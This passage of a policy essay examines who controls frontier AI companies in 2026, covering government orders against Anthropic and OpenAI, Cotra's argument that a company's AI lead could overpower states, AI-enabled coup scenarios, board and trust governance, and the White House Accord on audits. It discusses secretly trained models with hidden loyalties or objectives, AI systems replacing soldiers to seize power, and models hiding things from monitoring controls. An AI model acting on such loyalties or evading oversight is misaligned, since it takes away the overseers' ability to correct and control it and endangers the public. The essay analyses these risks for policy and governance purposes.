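The best defence of the designation is that ending one contract wouldn't have been enough. Contractors build Claude into products the Pentagon uses, so a restriction the Pentagon had rejected could still apply through those products. That justifies a rule about what goes into military systems, but not cutting a company off from its other customers. Employees of OpenAI and Google, who might have gained from Anthropic's exclusion, filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic, and so did a group of former military leaders.

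### Switching off a model

The Commerce Department got much faster results with its order of 12 June 2026, which led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In a letter to Amodei, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere, could use either model. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The order covered foreigners on Anthropic's staff. The company shut out Americans too because it couldn't separate them from foreign users at short notice.

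In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that the government had acted because someone had shown officials a "jailbreak", a way round the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from helping hackers. Anthropic said the technique found only minor flaws that were already known, and that other companies' public models could find them too. It thought that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. It did not dispute that a government should be able to block an unsafe model, but wanted a process set out in law, with clear technical grounds.

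The legal basis was weak in places. Officials relied on the 2018 export law, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and on a rule against helping the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown notes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, published on Mondaq, that the department had never treated a model itself as a controlled technology. The department had also said in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. A bill to give it power over remote access was still before Congress, which suggests that some lawmakers thought it lacked that power.

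One of Anthropic's customers sued, but Anthropic itself obeyed the order and negotiated. The department let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and withdrew the controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity and work with the government on standards and releases for future models, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. Officials had used an order of doubtful legality to gain continuing influence over the company's releases within 18 days, before most courts could have settled the case.

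OpenAI delayed a model release without being ordered to. On 26 June it said that it was holding back the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request and would start with a small group of vetted partners, as TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors* reports. It is less clear how much control officials had over who got access. OpenAI's public statement said only that it had shared the partners' details with the government. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) relays a report that Altman told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". Altman has also publicly complained about "the government picking the customers", which is consistent with that report.

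No law required OpenAI to agree, since the review in Trump's order of 2 June was voluntary. But two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, its closest rival had lost its two best models overnight. OpenAI called the delay a short-term step and said it shouldn't become the norm. The delay gives some support to Sacks's warning that companies would treat a voluntary review as compulsory. However, the threat that made waiting prudent came from export law, and the administration could have made that threat without any review.

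### The NSA and the codebreakers

In late 2026 the government went further and asked for a pause in research. The New York Times reported in early December that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their work on cryptography, with any further work going to a small team in touch with the agency. On 2 December the NSA said that leading AI companies had told it of discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others then publicly backed the government's call for organisations to upgrade their encryption, according to the Associated Press' *Tech Companies Back U.S. Call to Upgrade Encryption Systems* (2026).

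Anthropic and OpenAI replied to the report in a joint statement on 5 December. They said they had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause. They may have quietly agreed to pause some of the work, but outsiders could not easily tell that from a refusal.

If the companies did refuse, the NSA's legal options were poor. Outside nuclear weapons, the US government generally can't classify research that a private company does with its own money. The agency faced the same difficulty with university cryptographers around 1980, and settled for a system in which they could choose to send it their papers before publication. Export controls might stop the companies from sharing results with foreigners, including their own foreign staff, but don't forbid the research.

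### How China controls its companies

China's government has shown how far a state can go when no court is likely to stop it. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, criticised financial regulators in a speech. Days later they halted the share sale of Ant Group, the payments company he controlled, two days before trading was due to begin. The sale would have raised about $34 billion, then a world record. In 2021 the authorities fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for abusing its dominance over merchants, and Alibaba accepted the fine without going to court. Ma gave up control of Ant in 2023, and Ant paid a fine of nearly $1 billion later that year.

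China's controls on AI are more routine. Since August 2023 a company has had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before it offers the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. A technical standard from 2024 sets out how companies should test their models. One test uses at least 500 questions that a model ought to refuse, and the model must refuse 95 per cent of them. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. The United States has no compulsory check of this kind before release, although the Chinese one deals mainly with political content. The Chinese system also leaves a gap like the American one, because a company doesn't have to register a model that it uses only internally.

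The Communist Party also works inside companies. Company law requires private firms to support party branches, and a 2017 intelligence law obliges organisations to assist the security services. State bodies hold small stakes with special rights in units of ByteDance and Alibaba. A Chinese company in Anthropic's position could not realistically have refused the military publicly, let alone won a ruling against the defence minister.

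Even so, Bremmer goes too far in calling this control total if that means Beijing gets whatever it orders. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei chips instead of Nvidia's. The training runs kept failing, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training, which delayed the model by months. The crackdown on technology companies also frightened investors, and the government later tried to win the companies back. In February 2025 Xi Jinping invited Ma and DeepSeek's founder to a televised meeting where he encouraged private business.

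### Could Washington direct the work?

American officials have stopped one AI product, delayed another and shut a company out of a market. They have not yet made an AI company build something against its will. The Defense Production Act comes closest to allowing this. It lets the president require a company to fill government orders before those of other customers, and the government has used it to get ventilators and vaccine supplies. But the Commerce Department's rules under the act let a company refuse an order if the buyer won't meet the company's regular terms of sale or if the company doesn't supply the item.

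Anthropic could have argued that its two restrictions were regular terms. The Pentagon could have answered that it was asking for the same Claude it already had, and that the restrictions existed only in writing because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them on military systems. An order to retrain the model not to refuse certain tasks would have been much harder to defend as a purchase of an existing product. No court has had to decide, because Hegseth never carried out the threat.

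Compulsion would also have conflicted with the Pentagon's own argument. Michael's memo said that a supplier can hide biases in a model and that the buyer may not find them. If that is a danger with a company that argues with the Pentagon in public, the danger is greater with one working under orders, whose engineers can resign or do the job badly. A state can seize and guard a data centre, but it can't easily check whether unwilling researchers have done their best.

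For this reason, officials gain more from a company's cooperation than from its obedience, and they kept seeking cooperation from a company they had called a threat. In April, while Lin's first ruling blocked most of the orders, the NSA and NASA reportedly began using Mythos Preview, and Amodei had friendly talks at the White House. The Pentagon needed months to remove Claude. Even after the designation, the Pentagon did not get what it had demanded in February, because Anthropic kept both restrictions.

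The best support for the claim that companies rival states would be a case in which a home government had the authority to overrule a company, tried to, and failed. Anthropic's refusal comes close, but the government never used the one power that might have overruled the company, and it could get much the same service from someone else. Competition between the companies strengthens the government's position. No US agency trains its own frontier model, so if the leading companies all refused together, the Pentagon would have no replacement for years. But the companies want the contracts, and OpenAI had a deal within hours of Anthropic's refusal.

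## Could a lead in AI let a company overpower a state?

The US government could do without Anthropic because OpenAI sold a model that was about as good. It would lose that kind of alternative if one company pulled far ahead of the rest. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a Californian non-profit that measures what AI models can do, argues in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026) that a company could gain such a lead within months and might then threaten even the US military. Her argument doesn't depend on wealth, and no company earns as much as 1 per cent of world GDP, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*.

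The argument has five steps:

1. AI comes to do most of the work of AI research.
2. Progress in AI then speeds up enormously.
3. A company that was a few months ahead ends up with far more capable models than its rivals.
4. Nobody can defend against those models without using them, because human institutions and weaker AI systems can't keep up.
5. The company has power over the state, either because the police and the armed forces depend on its models, or because it keeps the best ones to itself and uses them to develop weapons.

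Cotra places the danger around "research parity", the point at which taking away the AI systems would slow research more than taking away all the people. When she defined the term in an earlier post on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she thought AI had probably not reached even "adequacy", the point at which research would continue at some pace with no people at all. She expected adequacy within a couple of years and parity a couple of years later.

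### How a three-month lead could widen

The faster AI improves, the larger the gap in capability that a lead of a few months creates. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests of AI models into one score. Since September 2024 the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI.

Suppose two companies follow the same path three months apart and learn nothing from each other. At 14 points a year, the leader is 3.5 points ahead, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro, which came out seven weeks apart. Now suppose the leader's progress becomes ten times faster. Three months later, the leader has gained 35 points, while the follower has only reached the leader's level from when the speed-up began. That 35-point lead is about the gap between GPT-4, released in March 2023, and GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026.

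If the follower then speeds up by the same amount, the gap stays at 35 points. If the leader keeps accelerating, the gap keeps growing.

| Pace of progress | Gap with a three-month lead | Gap with a one-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 14 points a year | 3.5 points | 1.2 points |
| Twice as fast | 7 points | 2.3 points |
| Ten times as fast | 35 points | 12 points |

The arithmetic is sound, but the index measures performance on tests. Nobody knows how many points would amount to a military advantage.

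Limits on compute would shrink the gap. AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, and a company that suddenly had millions more AI researchers would still have the same number of chips. If limited compute held the speed-up to three times instead of ten, a three-month lead would be worth about 10 points.

Copying would shorten a company's lead, since engineers change jobs and rivals study each other's products. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that explaining what drives the company's recent progress might give others "a road map", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

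Anyone who stole the weights of a leading company's model would catch up at once, if they had enough chips to run it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the *AI 2027* forecast, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that Chinese theft from a leading American company was "quite plausible". Such a theft would stop the company from dominating everyone, but only by giving a rival state the same model.

### How much AI speeds up research

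The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

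Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The tests also favour tasks with answers that are easy to verify, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, staff using Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence. A firmer number is that Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from this that coding agents had at least doubled a researcher's output, assuming the code was as good as before. Some of his colleagues disagree.

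AI is speeding up AI research, probably by a lot, but a doubling is far short of the tenfold pace in the example. METR also heard that AI was mostly assisting Anthropic's researchers and not yet doing the most important work alone.

Getting from two to ten depends on whether progress in AI software speeds up further progress. Better AI software amounts to more and better researchers, who improve the software again, but each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last. If doubling the total research effort more than doubles the software's efficiency, progress accelerates even with a fixed stock of chips, but if efficiency less than doubles, progress gradually slows. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) think the evidence suggests that progress could accelerate.

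METR saw no sign that compute, data or a shortage of ideas would hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. It isn't confident, because its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the work. But as Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team had not expected an acceleration this large, so a cautious forecast may underestimate progress.

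### How close the companies are

In June and July 2026, the best released models from Anthropic and OpenAI were within about 1.5 points of each other on Epoch AI's index. That gap equals five or six weeks of progress and is smaller than the margin of error. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that in March the top models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were also within 22 points of each other on a chess-style rating based on people's votes, a gap at which voters prefer the first model to the fourth about 53 per cent of the time.

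China is further behind. Its best models have trailed the American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four, according to Epoch AI. If AI progressed at ten times today's pace, a seven-month lead would mean a gap of about 80 points, more than the difference between Meta's small LLaMA-7B of February 2023 and the best model of summer 2026. On these figures, foreign governments have more to fear from an American company than Washington does, because the United States has several companies of nearly equal strength.

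But these comparisons cover only released models. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Mowshowitz thinks that without such models, someone could look at the scores and see no lasting acceleration. A government that relied on public tests could miss both the acceleration and any lead a company had gained since the last release.

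### Could others defend themselves?

The closest thing to a test of Cotra's fourth step came in spring 2026, when defenders depended on Anthropic for a few weeks for access to Mythos Preview. The dependence ended because OpenAI soon had a cyber model to offer too. Freely downloadable models were six to seven months behind the frontier in cyber capabilities in October, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Anthropic also chose to help the defenders, while another company could have demanded something in return for access.

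Most weapons, unlike hacking tools, have to be made in factories. In another post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes how widely experts disagree about how quickly AI could advance physical technology. Some think superhuman AI would produce centuries' worth of new technology within months or even days. Others think AI would first have to automate mines, chip factories and power plants, which would take years and be visible to outsiders. Sceptics expect research to go only modestly faster. A six-month lead might decide a war if the most rapid forecasts are right, but it might hardly matter if the sceptics are.

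METR's findings can't settle this, because they concern software. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate how soon AI could sustain itself without people. She thinks it is nearly imminent, and he thinks it might never happen. The least supported part of Cotra's argument is that a company could secretly develop advanced weapons, since it would need materials, machinery and test sites, all on some state's territory.

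### Data centres, power and staff

The company's own equipment is on a state's territory too. A large AI data centre uses as much electricity as a city, and it can't be hidden or moved. Officials could send in police or order the utility to cut the power. They might not need to go that far with Anthropic, because its cloud suppliers have a lot to lose by defying Washington. The company's engineers also live within reach of the courts. Copies of a model in a data centre abroad would be harder for the home state to reach, but another state would have power over them.

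All this makes open defiance by a company look hopeless for now. But a state can stop a company only if officials know in time that they need to act, and the US government has no right to the kind of data that METR saw. The state must also be able to bear the consequences. In 2026 the Pentagon needed months to remove Claude from its systems, although other companies sold good substitutes. If the armed forces relied on one company's models for defence and had no substitute, cutting off that company's power supply would disarm them.

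This makes a state's dependence on a company a more plausible source of power for the company than a secret arsenal. Officials would hesitate to regulate the company, tax it or enforce a contract against it, even if it never threatened anyone.

### Seizing power without many helpers

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, an Oxford research organisation, argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a small group could seize a country without the consent of its soldiers and officials if AI systems did their work. Anyone seizing a country has so far needed soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate, and those people can refuse. In August 1991, a KGB special forces unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed.

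Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways this might happen. A head of state could replace people in the army and the civil service with AI that openly obeys the leader. Someone at an AI company could secretly train models to serve a particular person, and the government might then install them. Or a few people could keep to themselves a model much better than anyone else's at hacking and strategy.

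Only the last of these requires the widening gap in Cotra's argument. A president could use a model no better than its competitors, provided some company agreed to supply it without restrictions. Davidson puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup at about 10 per cent over the next 30 years, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*. That estimate is a personal judgement about something that has never happened, so it shouldn't carry much weight and is less persuasive than the mechanism.

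### If the state takes control first

A reader called Linch replied to Cotra that partial or full nationalisation was much more likely, with the executive branch deciding what models are trained to value and when companies may release them. The Commerce Department's order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gives this some support. An administration that acted so fast over a jailbreak would very likely intervene if it believed a company was about to become more powerful than the government.

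The government might not believe this in time, though, and Linch doesn't find the prospect of a takeover reassuring. A government that took over the leading company would have the best models as well as the army and the police. The disagreement between Anthropic and the Pentagon over surveillance and weapons happened because two separate organisations had to agree. If the government controlled the company, a president could have the restrictions on those uses removed.

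### Cotra's two remedies

One way to stop a company from dominating is to keep several companies equally advanced in AI. Cotra doubts that anyone could arrange this precisely, and a close race leaves each company less time to make its models safe. She prefers two rules instead.

The first would require companies that use a model internally to sell it to anyone. Rivals and governments would then have the leader's best model as soon as its own researchers did, and could use it for defence.

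One difficulty with the rule is that some models are dangerous to sell. Under a strict version, Anthropic could not have used Mythos Preview to find software flaws without also offering it to criminals. Limiting sales to governments and approved defenders would help, but someone would have to choose them. Even if everyone had access to the same model, those with more compute could get more work out of it. Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, guesses that AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times as much compute as the public does. Buying the leading company's model would also make everyone even more dependent on that company.

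Cotra's other rule is meant to address that problem by requiring companies to train models to obey the law over the company. Internal controls would make it hard for anyone, including the chief executive, to secretly train them differently. A model running the army's computers would then refuse an illegal order from its maker.

But a model would need to determine what the law is, and even judges disagreed about that in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. If the model accepted the government's reading in such cases, it would give the executive most of the power that Cotra wants to keep from the company. If it relied on its own reading instead, it would be overruling elected officials.

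Secret training is also hard to detect. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The team that failed could only use the model as a customer would, without seeing its weights or its training data.

Cotra accepts that both rules need an outside body to check compliance. Work by her employer, METR, suggests how much such checks can matter. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and later judged that the company's August report understated the acceleration. METR could see the internal data behind the later judgement only because Anthropic had invited it to.

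## Checks inside the company: boards, trusts and auditors

An evaluator such as METR can tell Anthropic that it is wrong, but only Anthropic's managers can act on the finding. The managers answer to a board of directors, and whoever can replace the directors has the final say over what the company does, unless a law or court order overrides it.

In an ordinary American company, the shareholders elect the directors, usually once a year with one vote per share, and the directors hire and dismiss the chief executive. Shareholders can also sue the directors on the company's behalf. Microsoft and Nvidia work this way. The system restrains managers who lose investors' money, but people a model might harm have no vote unless they own shares.

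| | Who chooses the directors | Who can remove the chief executive | Who can sue | Effect of a stock-market listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary company | Shareholders | The board | Shareholders | More owners, public accounts |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, through his votes | The board, which Zuckerberg can replace | Shareholders | Listed since 2012, with his control intact |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | The board, which the foundation can replace | Two state attorneys general; investors with 2% of the shares | Investors would need only $2 million of shares to sue over the mission |
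| Anthropic | A trust chooses the majority, shareholders the rest | The board | Investors | Since November 2026, $2 million of shares is enough to sue over the mission |

### Founder control

Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13 per cent of Meta's shares but holds about 60 per cent of the votes, because his shares carry ten votes each and ordinary shares carry one. In 2019 a proposal to replace him as chairman with someone independent failed even though roughly 68 per cent of outside investors' votes supported it. Google's founders and Elon Musk at SpaceX have similar control.

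A founder in this position can ignore investors who want quick profits. Zuckerberg could therefore hold back a dangerous model for a year, but nobody at Meta could make him do it. Shareholders can still sue, as some did over privacy failures that had cost Meta billions of dollars in fines. Zuckerberg and the other defendants settled that case in July 2025, on the second day of the trial, for $190 million, which went to the company years after the harm.

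### Public benefit corporations

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Such a company names a public purpose in its charter, and its directors must balance that purpose, shareholders' profits and the interests of people the company affects. The directors have wide discretion, because a court will accept their balance if they were informed, had no personal stake in the decision and chose something a sensible person could approve.

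Only shareholders can sue the directors for getting the balance between profit and mission wrong, and in a private company they need at least 2 per cent of the shares between them. At Anthropic's opening market value of $1.5 trillion, that would have meant $30 billion of shares. In a listed company $2 million of shares is enough, so going public gave thousands of investors the right to enforce Anthropic's mission. Few of them are likely to use it, because most people buy shares to make money and enforcing the mission could reduce the company's profits.

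A company can also give up its benefit corporation status, which in Delaware takes a majority vote of the shareholders. xAI started in 2023 as a benefit corporation in Nevada and had dropped that status by May 2024.

### OpenAI's board against its chief executive

Under OpenAI's original structure, a non-profit controlled the business, and the non-profit's directors owed their duty to its mission of benefiting humanity, not to investors. On 17 November 2023 four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying, without giving an example, that he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

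Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it too, although he had voted to dismiss Altman. Many employees were also about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and that deal might now collapse. Altman returned after five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

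The directors had all the legal power they needed, but they lost because the staff could leave, a rich partner was ready to hire them, and the board never made a public case that might have won support. The affair did not test whether a board can stop a dangerous model. A law firm that reviewed it for the new board found that the dismissal came from a breakdown in trust, not from worries about the safety of OpenAI's products. A board with a frightening test result might have kept more of the staff on its side.

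### The foundation and the attorneys general

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of it, a stake then worth $130 billion, according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026). Microsoft got about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors got the rest. Only the foundation can appoint the company's directors, and it can remove them at any time.

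State attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI needed those of Delaware and California not to oppose the change. The two attorneys general negotiated several conditions. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. A safety committee of the foundation's board can order safeguards and halt a model's release. The attorneys general also get advance notice of major changes to the company's governance.

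On paper this is the strongest internal check at any leading AI company. But at the time of the restructuring, all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they would mostly be overruling themselves. The attorneys general gave the foundation a year to have at least two directors who aren't on the company's board, including the chair of the safety committee. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* adds that the committee doesn't publish its decisions, so outsiders can't tell how often it objects.

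### *Musk v. Altman*

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million, sued in 2024 and accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of breaking a promise to keep OpenAI a non-profit. He wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and a reversal of the 2025 restructuring, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*.

The case came to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. After three weeks of evidence, a nine-person jury unanimously decided in less than two hours that Musk had sued too late, as CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports. He had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it on 18 May and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal, and a separate competition claim was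 still open.

The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. Two law professors testified that they saw no problem with its for-profit arm, but the jury didn't need to decide whether they or Musk were right. Even a timely suit might not have changed OpenAI's structure. Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* notes that the judge was very reluctant to undo what the attorneys general had settled. That leaves the two attorneys general as the main outside enforcers of OpenAI's mission. Musk was an awkward substitute for them because he owns a competitor that would have gained from OpenAI's defeat.

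### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, announced in 2023, is run by a small group of trustees who own no stake in the company. They hold a special class of share that lets them elect directors, and Anthropic designed the trust so that the number they elect would grow in steps to a majority of the board. The company picked the first trustees, and trustees choose their successors.

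The trustees can't directly halt a training run or dismiss Dario Amodei. They would have to persuade the directors they chose to do it, or replace those directors. The 2023 design also let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust's powers without its consent. This protects investors from trustees who behave badly, but also from trustees who do their job in a way that costs investors money.

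The trustees have never publicly overruled Anthropic's managers, so nobody knows whether they would succeed. OpenAI's experience suggests that the outcome would depend as much on Anthropic's staff and the cloud companies that supply its compute as on the trust's legal documents.

Now that Anthropic is listed on the stock market, it has to publish accounts every quarter, and investors can sue if it misleads them. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the company's leaked prospectus warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning informs investors, but it also makes it harder for them to complain later that the company hid the danger. The share price will also react to every safety delay within minutes, and the employees who would have to support the delay own many of the shares.

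### Promises that companies rewrote

From 2023 to 2025, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy not to train or deploy models until adequate safeguards were in place. According to Just Security, the company almost entirely removed that promise when it revised the policy in February 2026. Its chief scientist said unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". TIME reported that Anthropic kept a narrower promise to delay development if it judged both that it was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

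Under the earlier policy, the board had to approve changes after consulting the trust, which had no veto. Whether the trustees accepted the change or could not prevent it, the arrangement failed to hold the company to its best-known promise.

Other companies have done much the same. In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself permission to relax its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Google dropped its 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025. Competition may well be the real reason in some of these cases, and a company would do little good by keeping a pointless promise while reckless rivals overtook it. But if a company can cancel a promise once it becomes hard to keep, the promise restrains the company only until then.

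### The White House Accord

Until autumn 2026, each company decided for itself whether to have outside auditors or a safety committee. On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a one-page document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the company signatories: Amodei for Anthropic, Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Zuckerberg for Meta, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Microsoft, which trains its own models, did not sign, though Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026) reports that it sent representatives to the lunch where the others did.

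The accord describes four layers of control. Its original text had no deadlines, but The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that officials and the six companies set some at a meeting on 3 December.

| Layer | Its job | Who picks the people | Date set in December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keep them from breaking into other systems | Management | Process announced by 31 December 2026; minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
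| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems | Management | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess the controls independently | The company | 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Receive the reports and make sure problems get fixed | The board | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

Banks and listed companies use a similar arrangement for their accounts, in which each layer can catch what the one before it missed. A model might hide something from the controls, and the internal team might be reluctant to embarrass its colleagues, whom an auditor has less reason to protect. But all the reports go to the board committee, which is only as independent as the board that appoints it. At Meta, Zuckerberg could replace the board if the committee angered him. At OpenAI, the committee would answer to directors chosen by the foundation.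 The same sentence in the accord therefore produces quite different checks in different companies.

Companies face no penalty for ignoring the accord, and no federal agency supervises it, as The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains. They don't have to publish what the auditors find, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*, so a damning audit could go no further than the board committee. The accord also leaves "alignment" (whether a model behaves as its makers intend) and "robust internal controls" undefined, as Luiza Jarovsky, a specialist in AI regulation, points out in Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked*. Auditors need a standard to judge companies against, and the signatories have left that standard to be settled at their own future meetings.

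Connor Martin used to negotiate binding security agreements with companies at the US Treasury. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, he writes that a government lawyer would immediately strike out the words "believe" and "should", on which the accord's main sentence depends, because nobody can ever show that a company has broken a commitment worded that way. This is slightly too harsh, since the accord's last lines, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), add that the companies "are committed to doing this". His larger objection is that the accord leaves the companies' commercial incentives unchanged, so spending on safety still competes with spending on better models.

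David Sacks welcomed the accord as far better than waiting years for an international agreement that would probably never come. Zuckerberg called it a significant positive step. Amodei, who had wanted much more, called it "a start". Even critics can find something to like in it, because the administration now endorses outside evaluators it had distrusted. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) reports that officials had been suspicious of many evaluators' ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good and often favours slower AI development. Sacks had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience".

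The obvious precedent is the voluntary commitments that President Biden obtained from many of the same companies in July 2023. Ben Buchanan, who helped draft them, told Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, that the Biden administration knew pledges alone would not be enough and followed them with the executive order that Trump later cancelled. The 2023 pledges did not prevent the break-ins by AI agents that came to light in summer 2026, although nobody can know how many others they prevented.

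Common Dreams reports that some members of Congress have introduced bills that would make safeguards compulsory. Draft state and federal rules also call for internal controls and outside auditors, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). A law could also specify who outside the company must receive the audits, which the accord doesn't do.

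The Federal Trade Commission has opened an investigation into several of the companies and can compel executives to testify and hand over documents (Baker Botts, *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026). A new federal task force is also considering how existing liability laws apply, and its report is due around the start of February 2027. The investigation could give the accord some indirect force, because the commission has long treated broken privacy promises as deception and might treat broken safety promises the same way. Companies would then have a reason to keep their public promises, but also to make them as vague as possible.

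### Who pays the evaluator?

Third-party evaluators are organisations outside the company that test its models or check its safety controls. Some are taxpayer-funded public bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute. METR doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has used free access to their models. Others sell their services, and the accord lets companies choose any of them and negotiate the terms.

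A company that pays its own evaluator can replace it with a more lenient one. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron while earning millions of dollars from it, and both firms collapsed in the accounting scandal that followed. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that participating companies instead pay into a pooled fund, and that an independent body appoint the evaluators and pay them from it. No company could then punish an unwelcome finding by withholding a fee.

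Evaluators are tied to AI companies by their careers as well as by money. METR's founder used to work at OpenAI, and few people can understand a frontier model's training without having worked at a company that trains one. Fixed terms and a waiting period before evaluators take jobs at the companies would help, but would also make it harder to recruit from an already small group.

Evaluators' access ranges from the product a customer gets to almost everything an employee can read. The level of access can determine an evaluation's result, as it did in Anthropic's hidden-objective experiment. Amodei has promised to give the evaluators Anthropic admits permanent access like an employee's. Sanger also attributes the idea of embedding outsiders to the accord, but its text calls only for an external auditor or evaluator and doesn't mention placing one inside the company.

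Evaluators who disagree with the company can tell its managers, its board or, if their contract allows it, the public. Publication has some effect, since METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk reports reached investors and journalists. It works less well when the company can redact the evidence, and hardly at all when the dispute is about a training run that will end before the report appears.

Anthropic compares its planned evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. Rosenbacke and colleagues think the comparison leaves out what makes bank supervision work. A bank can't stop paying a supervisor it dislikes, and the supervisor can escalate from questions to warnings to orders, and finally freeze a product or block a dividend. Even with these powers, supervisors can fail to prevent a collapse. The Swiss regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers,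 but never the strongest one, before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

### Has anyone ever said no?

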